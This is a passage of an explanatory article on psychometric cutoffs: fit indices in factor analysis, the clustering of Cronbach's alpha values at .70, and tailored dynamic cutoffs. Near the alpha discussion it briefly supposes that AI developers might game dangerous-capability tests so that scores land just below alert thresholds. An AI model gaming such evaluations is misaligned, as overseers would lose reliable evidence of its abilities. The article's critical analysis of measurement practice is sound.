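In the two-trait example, how much misspecification an RMSEA of .06 represents depends on reliability. A statistical model could leave out a correlation between the traits as large as .60 and still pass when reliability is .57, but only as large as .37 when reliability is .94. McNeish and Wolf responded by calculating a separate cutoff for each statistical model.

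Different errors can also produce the same fit-index value when the items are equally good. Song and Hong (2026), in *Reference-State Bootstrap Correction and Kernel Characterization of Residual-Based Fit Indices*, constructed populations with 15 items, three traits and loadings of .60. Omitting a second loading of .262 gave a CFI of .980, and so did omitting a correlation of .349 between the errors of two items. The omitted loading means that an item partly measures another trait, whereas the omitted correlation might arise because two items have similar wording.

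In another comparison, Song and Hong gave two statistical models the same CFI of .980 and the same degrees of freedom, then calculated a version of CFI that counts all unexplained correlations equally. The results were .9861 and .9938, so the first left more than twice as much squared correlation unexplained as the second.

### More data, fewer rejections

*In search of golden rules*, by Marsh, Hau and Wen, points out a contradiction in the reasoning behind the 1999 cutoffs. Hu and Bentler called a statistical model misspecified if it omitted something, and counted each rejection of it as a success. But many of these statistical models fit well enough to meet the new, stricter cutoffs. By that standard they were acceptable, so rejecting them should have counted as a mistake.

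The contradiction appears as the sample grows. In a small sample, an index varies widely around its true value, so some acceptable statistical models fail the cutoff by chance. In a large sample, the index stays close to its true value, so this rarely happens. The probability of "correctly" rejecting these statistical models therefore fell substantially as the sample size increased.

One of the 1999 statistical models, which omitted a correlation of .50 between two traits, has an RMSEA of about .05 in the population. If the value is exactly .05, the standard approximation for the chi-square statistic gives roughly these rejection rates:

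| People in the sample | RMSEA above .06 | Chi-square test at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 20% | 70% |
| 250 | 12% | 95% |
| 500 | 3% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | Under 1% | Nearly 100% |

A researcher who collects 1,000 answers instead of 150 is therefore much less likely to find the missing correlation with the RMSEA cutoff, but almost certain to find it with the chi-square test.

The .06 cutoff could be defended as the limit of how much misfit researchers are willing to tolerate. A statistical model with a true RMSEA of .05 should then pass, and a larger sample makes that correct decision more reliable. This defense is coherent, but it requires an argument that a missing correlation of .50 is tolerable. The 1999 simulation doesn't support that argument because the omission was an error to catch, and .06 can't be used both to detect that error and to mark it as tolerable.

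The same pattern appears in Bayesian versions of RMSEA and CFI, which *Probing beyond* tested in a simulation using the familiar cutoffs of .06 and .95. When the misspecified traits correlated at only .35, the indices detected the problem almost every time. When the correlation was .85, which made the error milder, they became less likely to detect it as samples grew. The posterior predictive p-value, a Bayesian test of whether the data look like what the statistical model predicts, was the exception and detected the error more often in larger samples.

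Wen, Hau and Marsh (2004), in *STRUCTURAL EQUATION MODEL TESTING*, therefore proposed replacing the 1999 rules with a chi-square test at an extremely low significance level. Such a test would rarely reject a correct statistical model but would detect errors better as the sample grew. *In search of golden rules* also reported that all the indices worked better for comparing nested statistical models, where one is a restricted version of the other, than for judging a single model. For example, a researcher can measure how much the fit improves when the two traits are allowed to correlate.

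### Longer questionnaires, shorter ones and answers in categories

Adding items can hide an error as well. In the two-trait example, suppose every item has a loading of .70. With five items per trait, omitting the correlation of .50 gives an RMSEA of .073 and a CFI of .945, and the statistical model fails both cutoffs. With ten items per trait, the same omission gives an RMSEA of .037 and a CFI of .974, and the model passes both. RMSEA is the square root of total misfit divided by degrees of freedom, and it falls because misfit rises only from about .19 to .23 while the degrees of freedom rise from 35 to 170. SRMR stays at about .17, so here it would reveal the omission.

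Short questionnaires have the opposite problem. *Meaning in life and psychological wellbeing as predictors of academic self-efficacy*, a study of Peruvian university students, fitted a one-trait model to five items about whether people feel their lives have meaning. The model had 5 degrees of freedom, an RMSEA of .238 and an SRMR of .069. The researchers attributed the poor fit partly to the few degrees of freedom and partly to a reverse-worded item that correlated weakly with the rest.

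The degrees of freedom partly explain the high RMSEA, since the same total misfit spread over 87 of them would give a value of only .057. But chance can't explain a value of .238. Even with 100 people, a correct statistical model of this size would have an RMSEA above .11 in only about 5% of samples. The CFI was also low, at .850. The weak item is the more useful part of the explanation because other researchers can examine and reword it.

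*A Re-Evaluation of the Utility of Symptom Checklist-90-Revised for Measuring the Spectra* reports two statistical models with poor RMSEA values but adequate CFI and good SRMR values. The researchers set the RMSEA aside, citing a simulation by Kenny and colleagues in which good statistical models with few degrees of freedom often had a poor RMSEA. But the study had 1,594 participants, and with that many people, a correct statistical model would have an RMSEA above .05 in fewer than 5% of samples, even with only one degree of freedom. Researchers can turn a warning about a cutoff into another rule of thumb and apply it where its conditions don't hold.

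People usually answer questionnaires by choosing one of a few ordered categories, for example from "Almost Never" to "Almost Always." Ordinary maximum likelihood estimation treats these answers as continuous measurements. Alternatives first estimate how strongly the attitudes underlying the categories correlate, then fit the model to those correlations by weighted least squares. The choice of method affects chi-square, and therefore RMSEA and CFI.

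*Observed Agreement Problems between Sub-Scales and Summary Components of the SF-36*, a study of a widely used health questionnaire, describes conflicting advice on how to adjust the cutoffs. Nye and Drasgow wanted stricter criteria for such data, to avoid accepting inadequate statistical models. Flora and Curran found that full weighted least squares inflates chi-square and rejects too many correct statistical models, while a simpler version that uses only the diagonal weights is more accurate. The SF-36 researchers tried Nye and Drasgow's cutoff formulas, but with their very large sample the formulas produced complex numbers, which cannot serve as cutoffs. They therefore returned to Hu and Bentler's 1999 benchmarks, which had been derived for maximum likelihood.

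Even for continuous answers, the calculation relies on assumptions about chi-square that real data often violate. In *Fit Indices Versus Test Statistics*, Yuan (2005) notes that extreme answers typically make the usual statistic larger than the theory predicts. Yuan found that the distributions of common fit indices changed substantially with the sample size, the distribution of the data and the statistic used to compute them, and concluded that an index measures these things in addition to fit. Sivo and colleagues found that the shape of the data hardly mattered for correct statistical models in the 1999 design, but this result may not extend far beyond that design.

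### Does a statistical model have to fit exactly?

Despite these problems, supporters of approximate fit think going back to the chi-square test would be a mistake, because a statistical model can be useful without being exactly true. Almost any item about exhaustion will reflect some other trait a little, and a coach who wants to identify burned-out athletes doesn't need a model that accounts for every such overlap.

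Because the chi-square test depends on sample size, it can also reject a statistical model over a trivial discrepancy. With 87 degrees of freedom and a true RMSEA of only .01, a statistical model would usually pass with 1,000 people but almost always fail with 10,000. Goretzko and colleagues make the same complaint about large samples, although they regard greater statistical power as generally desirable.

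Rejecting a model also does little to show what is wrong with it. *A cautionary note on testing latent variable models* points out that a statistical model combines many hypotheses, and a significant chi-square does not show that all of them are false. The cause may be one false hypothesis, a sample that mixes different kinds of people, answers that are not independent, or severely non-normal data. The article still calls it an illusion that approximate fit indices have fewer problems.

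*Shame for disrespecting evidence* (Hayduk, 2014) defends the exact test and denies that every statistical model must fail it in a large sample. For a correct statistical model, the gap between the observed and implied covariances shrinks at the same rate as the sample grows, so chi-square stays near the degrees of freedom. If chi-square keeps rising with sample size, something is wrong with the statistical model. A large sample may well include people to whom different causes apply, but Hayduk attributes the resulting test failure to the researcher who put them into one statistical model.

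Hayduk mainly objects that a small misfit doesn't imply a small error. Suppose exhaustion makes athletes care less about their sport. A statistical model in which caring less causes the exhaustion may reproduce the covariances equally well, but it would lead a coach to treat the wrong problem. Adding enough traits can also produce a nearly perfect fit, whether or not the traits exist. If a badly wrong statistical model can fit perfectly, a slightly altered version of it will misfit only slightly. Researchers who dismiss a significant chi-square as the result of minor overlaps between items therefore need to show that the overlaps caused it.

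In 2007, Paul Barrett went further and opposed any use of fit indices as evidence that a statistical model is acceptable. Hayduk quotes him recommending "banning ALL such indices from ever appearing in any paper" for that purpose. Hayduk also rejects using several indices together, or confidence intervals around them, because all are calculated from the same covariances and can't reveal an error that those covariances don't.

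This argument also limits the chi-square test, since a statistical model that reverses cause and effect can pass it as easily as it passes an RMSEA cutoff. The reliability paradox affects the test too. In the two-trait example, with 100 people, the test would detect the missing correlation about 77% of the time when reliability is .94 but only about 25% of the time when it is .57. More data can solve this problem for the chi-square test. With 1,000 people, it would almost always detect the error at either level of reliability, whereas the RMSEA at a reliability of .57 would settle at .049 and the statistical model would pass.

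The dispute is therefore mostly about what a researcher should do after a failed test. A researcher who follows a fixed cutoff and gets a significant chi-square with an RMSEA of .05 reports good fit and moves on. Hayduk would have the researcher look for the items responsible and find out why they don't fit. That takes longer and may turn up only a harmless overlap, but the RMSEA alone can't show whether the overlap is harmless.

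## Reliability scores that cluster at .70

A cutoff can also change which scores get published. The best evidence concerns Cronbach's alpha, the most widely reported estimate of a questionnaire's reliability. Researchers commonly want an alpha of at least .70. Lance and colleagues found that researchers credit this figure to Nunnally but omit the conditions Nunnally attached to it. In *Internal Consistency Reliability*, Neuendorf (2025) recalls journal reviewers criticizing some of Neuendorf's manuscripts for alphas they considered too low.

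### How dropping an item can raise alpha

For a questionnaire with k items, let sᵢ² be the variance of item i and s_T² the variance of the total score. Then:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σsᵢ² / s_T²)

If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others, the total varies more, and alpha rises toward 1. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (Lee, 2026) describes alpha as a lower bound on the reliability of the total score. This holds as long as the items' random errors are unrelated.

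A high alpha doesn't show that the items measure a single trait. Panayides found in *Coefficient Alpha* that tests of several different things can have high alphas if they have enough items. For example, if a test has ten items about worry and ten about an unrelated trait, with correlations of .40 within each set and zero between them, its alpha is .82.

Suppose an anxiety questionnaire has four items about worry and one about physical symptoms, such as a racing heart. Each item has a variance of 1. The worry items correlate .40 with one another but only .15 with the physical item. The total score has a variance of 5 + 2 × (6 × .40 + 4 × .15) = 11, so alpha is 5/4 × (1 − 5/11), or .68. Without the physical item, the variance is 8.8 and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/8.8), or .73.

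The shorter questionnaire passes, but it no longer asks about the body. If each of the five items correlates .30 with a clinician's rating of anxiety, dropping one also makes the total score a worse guide to that rating:

| Version | Alpha | Correlation with the clinician's rating |
|---|---|---|
| All five items | .68 | .45 |
| Four worry items | .73 | .40 |

*The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025), which describes the development of a physics test, refers to this kind of tradeoff as the attenuation paradox.

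Dropping items is standard advice. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, a guide for researchers, recommends deleting items that barely correlate with the total score. This is reasonable when an item is badly worded, but some items correlate weakly with the rest only by chance, and a researcher who removes them and then computes alpha from the same answers will get an inflated value. Kopalle and Lehmann simulated this procedure in *Alpha Inflation?* and found that the inflation can be substantial. It was larger in small samples and when researchers kept a smaller fraction of the original items.

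*Which reported inputs govern molecular docking reproducibility?* (2026) checked whether 50 papers on molecular docking, which predicts how a molecule binds to a protein, reported each of 12 details. The researchers state openly that they scored the papers on only five of these items, with an alpha of .73, because all 12 together had an alpha of .62. They kept the other seven as a descriptive checklist. One of the seven was the random seed, which only one of the 50 papers reported. An omission that common is worth knowing about, but an item on which nearly every paper scores the same adds almost nothing to alpha.

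### The excess at .70

Hussey, Alsalti and colleagues (2025), in *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70*, looked for signs of such practices in three large collections of published alphas:

| Collection | Alpha values | Source |
|---|---|---|
| American Psychological Association journals | More than 30,000 | More than 74,000 articles |
| Industrial and organizational psychology journals | More than 89,000 | More than 14,000 articles |
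| PsycTests, a database of measures published since 1894 | More than 67,000 | More than 60,000 measures |

Hussey and colleagues examined the distribution of reliability scores at .70, .80 and .90, the three usual cutoffs, and reported robust evidence of an excess at .70. One measure of such an excess is the caliper ratio, the number of values just above a cutoff divided by the number in an equally narrow band just below it. Without distortion, the ratio should be close to 1. Lee gives their ratios at .70 as 1.60 to 1.71, so more than 60% of the values near that cutoff were on the passing side.

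Hussey and colleagues conclude that justifiable measurement practices can't explain the excess. Better questionnaires, for instance, would move the whole distribution upward without creating a step at .70. Rounding to one decimal place would add values at .50 as well as at .70. Most alphas are well above .70, so one would expect more values just above the cutoff than just below it in any case, but only slightly more.

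Significance tests show a similar pattern at their cutoff of .05. *Distributions of p-values smaller than .05 in psychology* examined 258,050 test results from eight journals and found unusually many p-values just below .05 in three of them. This excess disappeared when the researchers recalculated the p-values, and they found direct evidence of incorrect rounding in all eight journals.

Checking alphas this way usually requires the raw answers. Lee computed reliability from the raw data of 889 public datasets and compared the alphas for three kinds of measure with an earlier collection of published values. Of the computed alphas, 14.8% were below .70, compared with 6.8% of the published ones. Selective reporting could explain the gap, but so could the choice of questionnaires. The published values came from established instruments in management research, while the public datasets were more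 varied.

The gap had been 26.5 percentage points until Lee noticed that the analysis had failed to reverse items worded in the opposite direction in some questionnaires. Reversing them removed about 70% of the gap. A low alpha is thus a good reason to look for mistakes, but a researcher who gets .75 may never check. Lee also found no clustering at the cutoffs among the computed values, but with so few datasets the test could detect only a ratio of at least 2.6 at .70.

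### How the excess could arise

Besides dropping items, researchers can choose among questionnaires. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Measurement Matters*, researchers have used more than 280 scales for the severity of depression, with little overlap in content. Researchers can also choose among reliability coefficients. Lee computed six for the same collection of datasets, and the estimated share with reliability below .80 ranged from 26% to 52% depending on the coefficient.

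Alpha also depends on the sample. In *Measurement reliability, construct validity, and transparent reporting*, Goos, Bakker and colleagues (2026) recalculated alpha for 19 measures from the Many Labs projects, in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known psychology studies. For 14 of the measures, alpha varied between laboratories more than chance would explain. A team that runs several studies could therefore get a passing alpha in one and a failing alpha in another with the same items.

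Researchers may also leave out a low alpha, or journals may reject the paper that contains it. *Fitting RI-CLPM Is Not Enough* (2026), a review of longitudinal studies, identified 579 variables for which a reliability estimate made sense. The papers gave no estimate, or an unclear one, for 127 of them. But 57 variables had at least one published estimate below .70, and the papers didn't discuss the problem for 27 of those.

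Goos and colleagues found some support for selective reporting. The original studies reported reliability more often for measures that turned out to have a high average alpha in the replications. However, the reported alphas were typically lower than those averages, and one would expect them to be higher if the original researchers had inflated them.

The caliper ratio can't distinguish between these routes. Suppose that the bands just above and just below .70 would hold equal numbers of alphas if nobody interfered. Several different histories could then produce a ratio of 1.65:

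| What happened | Share missing from just below .70 | Share of values just above .70 that researchers pushed there |
|---|---|---|
| Low values went unpublished | 39% | None |
| Researchers moved values from just below .70 to just above it | 25% | 20% |
| Researchers raised values from well below .70 to just above it | None | 39% |

A reader who sees an alpha of .71 therefore can't infer that the researchers manipulated it. Even in the last row, about six in ten such values are genuine. An alpha of .78 may also result from dropping items, although it would attract less suspicion. Similarly, if many AI models scored just below their developers' alert thresholds, a regulator would have reason to investigate but couldn't tell from the scores alone which companies had gamed their tests.

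### Passing the usual check and failing others

Researchers can also choose which properties of a questionnaire to test. Hussey and Hughes (2020), in *Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology*, evaluated 26 scales from 15 questionnaires, using data from 144,496 experimental sessions. When they considered only internal consistency, which is what alpha measures, 88% of the scales appeared good.

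Hussey and Hughes then also checked whether people got similar scores on retaking the test, immediately and after a delay, whether the items had the intended factor structure, and whether the scale worked the same way across age groups and genders. Only one of the 26 scales (4%) did well on all the checks. The less often researchers reported a kind of test, the more often the scales failed it. Hussey and Hughes call exploiting the freedom to choose which tests to report "v-hacking" (validity hacking).

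Requiring a scale to pass every check is a strict rule. If a sound scale had a 90% chance of passing each of six independent checks, it would pass all six only 53% of the time. Some of the scales that failed may therefore be sound, but if every scale were sound and had those odds, far more than 4% would have passed.

Replication Index's *Hidden invalidity of personality measures* (2019), a blog post, disputes the result on other grounds. It objects that Hussey and Hughes ignored whether the scales correlate with other measures of the same trait and differ from measures of other traits. It also blames some of the failures on the statistical model. For the Big Five, a set of broad personality traits that includes extraversion, Replication Index compared a simple structure with one that added two method factors, which represent influences on the answers other than the traits:

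| Statistical model of the 44 items | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple structure | .734 | .068 | .110 |
| With two method factors | .953 | .030 | .032 |

The post defends the second model by citing 1996 research that had already shown a simple structure doesn't fit Big Five data. This gives a reason for the change that doesn't depend on the improved CFI. Adding a path is more questionable when the only reason is that it improves the fit.

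Factor analysis software makes such searches easy. The software can estimate how much chi-square would fall if the researcher freed each path that the model fixes at zero. A three-trait model of 15 items has 135 obvious candidates, made up of 30 extra loadings and 105 correlations between the items' errors. Even if the original model is exactly right, about seven of these will look significant at the 5% level by chance. A researcher who adds the paths that lower chi-square most and reports the new CFI is no longer testing the structure specified in advance.

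A small adjustment to a model can move a result across a nearby cutoff. Appleby and colleagues' statistical model of the burnout questionnaire had a CFI of .899, and one additional path that lowered chi-square by about 3 would have brought it to .90. Each added path uses up a degree of freedom, and their model still had all 87, so they evidently didn't add one. Readers can make the same check whenever a paper reports the degrees of freedom.

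### Do the proposed remedies work?

Hussey and colleagues suggest more transparency, standardized protocols and preregistration. Researchers who preregister a study record, before seeing the data, which items they will use and how they will score them. They could still drop an item later, but readers could see that they had changed the plan.

Goos and colleagues found that the preregistered, structured protocols used in the Many Labs replications contained all the information needed to reuse a measure in 45.5% of cases, compared with 5.2% for the original studies. They attribute the improvement partly to the structured format. But the comparison was not an experiment, and the replicators also had a stronger reason to describe their procedures in detail.

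The replications reported a reliability coefficient for only 4 of 35 multi-item measures, compared with 13 of 38 in the original studies. Part of the difference may be because Goos and colleagues compared replication protocols with finished articles, and a protocol written before data collection can't contain an alpha from the new data. Neither comparison shows whether preregistration reduces the excess of reliability scores at .70.

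Standardization was also incomplete. The replicators modified 54.5% of the measures in some way, and in one case replaced a 48-item measure of conscientiousness with two items. Goos and colleagues also changed their preregistered plan, loosening 14 of their 23 criteria for good reporting after early results made the criteria seem too strict. They disclosed the change and published the results under the original criteria, so readers can judge how much it mattered.

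Lee recommends reporting a standard error with every reliability coefficient, along with a strict and a lenient estimate. With five items and 200 people, an alpha of .70 has a standard error of about .03 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly .63 to .76. A reviewer who saw that interval would have little reason to accept an alpha of .71 and reject one of .69, so researchers would gain less by dropping an item to raise alpha above .70.

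## Replacing fixed cutoffs with cutoffs tailored to each statistical model

If no single cutoff suits every questionnaire, researchers can calculate a new one each time. They already do something similar when they plan sample sizes, because the number of people a study needs depends on its design. *Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs* (McNeish and Wolf, 2023) gives the example of a study of 40 people, which has an 87% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect if it measures the same people twice, but only a 34% chance if it compares separate groups.

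Millsap proposed tailored cutoffs for fit indices in 2007, but few researchers adopted them. McNeish and Wolf suspect that most researchers didn't know how to write the simulations these cutoffs require, and that methodologists had little incentive to write them for others. Their version, the dynamic fit index method, automates the simulations through free software and a website.

### How the software finds a cutoff

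Boivin, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *A tutorial on evaluating confirmatory factor analysis with lavaan and dynamic*, describe the procedure for a statistical model with several traits:

1. The researcher fits the statistical model to the real answers and gives the software the estimated loadings, the correlations between the traits and the sample size.
2. The software adds a path that the researcher left out. It takes the item with the weakest loading and links it to the most reliably measured trait, using a second loading as large as the first. If that would explain more than all of the item's variance, the software uses a smaller loading.
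3. It generates 500 data sets from this altered version and fits the researcher's original statistical model to each. The original is now wrong by a known amount.
4. It looks for a cutoff that at least 95% of these results fail. For RMSEA, that is the 5th percentile of the 500 values.
5. It generates new data sets from the original statistical model and fits the same model to them. The model is now correct, so no more than 5% of the results should fail the cutoff.

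McNeish and Wolf tried this on six ability tests taken by 301 people. The statistical model had two traits and seven degrees of freedom, compared with three traits and 87 degrees of freedom in the 1999 simulation. The software calculated cutoffs that would detect a missing loading of .436:

| Index | Observed value | Usual benchmark | Tailored cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | .986 | .95 | .986 |
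| RMSEA | .065 | .06 | .073 |
| SRMR | .043 | .08 | .036 |

RMSEA now passes, SRMR now fails, and CFI, which had seemed excellent, is right at the cutoff. The calculation took about 22 seconds, but the researcher still has to decide which index to rely on.

Groskurth, Bhaktha and Lechner (2025) found in *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* that none of the existing tailoring methods helps with that decision. Their method also simulates correct and misspecified statistical models, then draws a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each index. The curve shows how many misspecified models and how many correct ones each possible cutoff would reject. Researchers keep only the indices that separate correct from misspecified models well, and give the most weight to the best one.

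### Several levels of misfit

For a statistical model with three or more traits, the dynamic method can also grade misfit into levels. After finding cutoffs for one missing path, the software adds a second missing path and repeats the simulation. The number of levels is one less than the number of traits, so a three-trait questionnaire has two levels.

Boivin and colleagues applied this to a 13-item questionnaire on how well students think they have met their academic goals, which 527 undergraduates had answered:

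| Index | Observed value | Usual benchmark | One missing path | Two missing paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | .975 | .95 | .987 | .983 |
| RMSEA | .171 | .06 | .062 | .075 |
| SRMR | .049 | .08 | .025 | .026 |

All three indices are worse than both sets of cutoffs, so the misfit is larger than two missing paths would produce. If the indices had fallen between the two sets, the misfit would be between what one and two missing paths produce. If they had been better than the cutoffs for one missing path, the misfit would be smaller than that error produces.

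Under the usual benchmarks, CFI and SRMR pass easily and only RMSEA fails. Boivin and colleagues show that a researcher could still call the fit acceptable by arguing that RMSEA is often misleadingly high when loadings are strong and degrees of freedom are few. But this statistical model has 62 degrees of freedom. By the standard formula, a correct model with that many degrees of freedom would have an RMSEA above about .025 in only 5% of samples of 527 people. The tailored cutoffs make this excuse harder to use because they already allow for the loadings and the degrees of freedom.

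### When there is no cutoff

If no cutoff catches 95% of the misspecified statistical models without rejecting too many correct ones, the software looks for one that catches at least 90%. If none does, it gives no cutoff.

McNeish and Wolf encountered this problem in a simulation with three answer categories, most answers in the highest category and loadings of .60. With 500 people, the software found no usable cutoff for CFI, RMSEA or SRMR. With 1,000 people, it found a cutoff for each index, and these cutoffs correctly flagged between 94% and 97% of the misspecified models.

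A missing cutoff means the researcher can't tell from the data whether the statistical model contains the error in question, and needs more participants or better items. Someone using the fixed benchmarks would never find this out, since a CFI can always be compared with .95. A dangerous-capability test could have the same problem. If AI models with and without an ability get similar scores, no alert threshold will separate them, and an AI company needs a better test before it debates where to set the threshold.

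### Equivalence testing

With any of these cutoffs, a statistical model passes unless there is evidence against it. Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher states the largest tolerable misfit, and the statistical model passes only if the data make a misfit that large implausible.

Suppose the tolerable RMSEA is ε. If the true misfit were exactly that large, χ² would follow a noncentral chi-square distribution, which is shifted upward by an average of

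λ = df × (N − 1) × ε²

The statistical model passes at the 5% level if its χ² is below the 5th percentile of this distribution. A model whose misfit is at or beyond the limit therefore passes at most 5% of the time.

Consider three studies that each find an RMSEA of .051 with 87 degrees of freedom:

| People | χ² | RMSEA | Smallest tolerance at which the model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109 | .051 | About .079 |
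| 500 | 200 | .051 | About .060 |
| 2,000 | 540 | .051 | About .055 |

A researcher willing to tolerate an RMSEA of .07 would accept the statistical model in the two larger studies but not in the smallest, because with only 100 people the true misfit could easily be above .07. An abstract posted by IFP (2023), a New York University site, reports simulations with the same pattern. Equivalence tests were good at identifying well-fitting statistical models in medium and large samples, and in small samples they were less likely than traditional fit indices to support a poorly fitting one.

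Unlike the chi-square test, equivalence testing doesn't penalize researchers for collecting more data. But it doesn't solve the reliability paradox. As Goretzko and colleagues point out, the adjusted cutoffs account for sample size and degrees of freedom but not the loadings. A statistical model that omits a correlation of .50 between two poorly measured traits can have a true RMSEA of .049, so with a large enough sample it would pass an equivalence test with a tolerance of .06.

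### How well the methods work

McNeish compared the fixed cutoffs from 1999 with two newer methods, equivalence testing and dynamic cutoffs, in *Generalizability of Dynamic Fit Index, Equivalence Testing, and Hu & Bentler Cutoffs* (2023). McNeish first examined two real applications in which the methods had led to different conclusions, then ran two simulation studies to test how well each method distinguished correct statistical models from misspecified ones under varying conditions. Both newer methods did better than the fixed cutoffs, and the dynamic cutoffs were the least affected by features such as the number of items and the size of the loadings.

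The size of the improvement depends on the setting. In one simulation, McNeish and Wolf generated answers from two traits and fitted a statistical model with only one. These are the detection rates with 12 items and 400 people:

| Loading of the main items | RMSEA cutoff of .06 | CFI cutoff of .95 | SRMR cutoff of .08 | Dynamic cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .60 | 66% | 95% | 0% | 97–100% |
| .75 | 69% | 58% | 0% | 97–100% |
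| .90 | 71% | 0% | 0% | 96–100% |

Despite their higher detection rates, the dynamic cutoffs wrongly rejected the statistical model at most 3% of the time when the answers came from one trait.

However, McNeish helped invent the method, and some of the tests favored it. In a simulation with three traits, the error was missing second loadings, the kind of error the software uses to set its cutoffs. The results show that the method detects the kinds of error its cutoffs are based on across a wide range of questionnaires. They are weaker evidence about other kinds, such as a reversed cause and effect.

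The simulated data also have to resemble the real answers. McNeish and Wolf repeated the 1999 simulation with a five-point answer scale. The RMSEA cutoff of .06 caught 99% of misspecified statistical models when the answers were continuous and normally distributed, 77% when they were on a symmetric five-point scale and 53% when they were on a skewed one. Dynamic cutoffs also missed more errors if the software generated continuous data for a questionnaire with five answer options. In one setting with 800 people, the RMSEA cutoff caught only 36% of the errors when the software did this, compared with 96% when it simulated five-point answers.

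*Direct Discrepancy Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs for Arbitrary Covariance Structure Models* (McNeish and Wolf, 2024) extended the method to any statistical model of covariances, including mediation models, in which one variable affects another through a third. The newer version also handles missing, non-normal and categorical data. It introduces misfit directly into the covariances, so the software doesn't need a rule for choosing a missing path in each type of model, and the results can be interpreted the same way across types. A Swedish study, *Item response theory modelling of the trait emotional intelligence questionnaire-short form*, used it to classify fit as close, fair or mediocre. The method doesn't offer a cutoff for SRMR.

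### Re-evaluating published questionnaires

To see how published statistical models would do under tailored cutoffs, Goretzko and colleagues took the best-fitting model from each of 220 articles. They first applied three sets of fixed rules. Under the 1999 benchmarks, 64.5% of the models had unacceptable fit. Under Browne and Cudeck's older, more lenient rules, only 9% were "unemployable." Under rules from Schermelleh-Engel and colleagues, 40% did not show good fit on any index.

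They could calculate tailored cutoffs for only 34 of the 221 studies in their review, because the software needs a full set of standardized loadings and a suitable estimation method. For these, they compared dynamic cutoffs with ezCutoffs, a method that simulates only correct statistical models and rejects any result that would be unusual for one:

| Index | Average ezCutoff | Models that passed | Average dynamic cutoff | Models that passed |
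|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | .975 | 18.2% | .973 | 14.3% |
| RMSEA | .024 | 0% | .053 | 14.3% |
| SRMR | .050 | 47.6% | .050 | 33.3% |

Most of the models failed on every index, even though Goretzko and colleagues had chosen the best-fitting model from each study. The percentages are rough. None of the nonzero percentages corresponds to a whole number of models out of 34, so each must be based on fewer models, perhaps because some articles didn't report every index. Studies that publish all their loadings may also differ from those that don't.

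Goretzko and colleagues attribute most of the misfit to the assumption that each item measures only one trait. They would rather researchers let some items load on a second trait than keep a simpler structure that doesn't match the answers.

They also found a weakness in the tailored cutoffs. Methods that limit how often correct statistical models are rejected become stricter as the sample grows, and may eventually reject a model over a negligible error. In small samples they can be too lenient. Goretzko and colleagues think tailored cutoffs work reasonably well only with about 300 to 700 people. This weakness applies most clearly to ezCutoffs. A dynamic cutoff is based on a particular error, so in a large sample it settles near the value that error produces.

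### How much misfit matters?

The software can calculate which RMSEA corresponds to a missing loading of .436, but people have to judge whether leaving out that loading matters. Groskurth and colleagues define a misspecified statistical model as one that differs from the truth "to an intolerable degree," so someone must decide what is intolerable. Goretzko and colleagues think the answer should depend on how the statistical model will be used. A slightly wrong one may be good enough for comparing the averages of two groups, but diagnosing individual patients requires a higher standard. Licensing boards face a similar problem when they set passing scores, and they often ask panels of experts for a judgment.

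The dynamic method supplies a default, so researchers don't have to answer the question, but the default varies between questionnaires. The default missing path had a loading of .436 for the six ability tests but only .290 for the student questionnaire. Most of the student questionnaire's items had loadings above .85, and several were around .95, so little variance remained for a second trait to explain. Two questionnaires that both pass at the first level have therefore been tested for errors of different sizes.

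The default depends on the researcher's own results, because the simulation starts from the fitted statistical model. If that model is badly wrong, its estimated loadings may be wrong too, and the software will calculate cutoffs for a questionnaire whose loadings differ from the real one's. Boivin and colleagues also note that their statistical model fixes all second loadings at zero, so the cutoffs may reject a useful model because of many small overlaps. They suggest a Bayesian analysis that allows small second loadings, which can show whether the misfit comes from many trivial overlaps or a few serious ones.

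Researchers can also apply tailored cutoffs as mechanically as fixed ones. They could add paths until the CFI reaches .987, just as they now add them to reach .95. Boivin and colleagues warn against this.

Having two accepted standards gives researchers another way to cherry-pick. The student questionnaire did better under the fixed cutoffs, but *Time for a Measurement Check-Up*, a 2022 study of questionnaires on relationship and sexual satisfaction, found mixed fit by fixed cutoffs and good fit by dynamic ones. That study reported both results, but a less careful researcher could report only the better one.

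Choosing the standard in advance helps if the rule is sensible. *Validation of the Parent-report Pandemic Anxiety Scale (PAS-P)* (2024) preregistered both kinds of cutoff, but it also counted a result as a partial success if the indices came within 0.20 of their thresholds. Read literally, this rule would include a CFI of .75, though the researchers may have meant 0.020 rather than 0.20.

### The case for abandoning cutoffs

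*Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices* (2023) argues against applying the same cutoffs to every model, but treats tailored cutoffs as a possible replacement. Barrett's proposal to ban fit indices as evidence of acceptable fit would rule out both fixed and tailored cutoffs.

McNeish and Wolf also take a more radical view seriously and question whether cutoffs are a good idea at all. They call their own method a "smarter way to play a game governed by silly rules." They note that the main professional standards for testing list five ways to show that a test is valid, and that fit indices amount to half of one. They also recommend checking local fit, which is how well the statistical model reproduces the relationship between each pair of items.

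After the student questionnaire failed the tailored cutoffs, Boivin and colleagues looked for the cause and found that one item accounted for more of the misfit than any other. When they let it load on all three traits, its loadings were .513 on the intended trait (mastering the material), .342 on doing better than other students, and .112 on the third trait. They kept the item because the pattern might be peculiar to this sample, but recommended further research on it. This result is much more useful to someone revising the questionnaire than a CFI of .975, because it shows which item to examine.

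Such an investigation takes time and judgment, and reviewers can't check it as quickly as they can check a number. In this example, the researchers investigated because the statistical model failed the tailored cutoffs, while the fixed benchmarks would have given them an excuse not to. That is a reasonable argument for keeping some kind of cutoff as a signal to look more closely, even for people who don't think it should decide whether the statistical model is acceptable.

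### Who uses tailored cutoffs?

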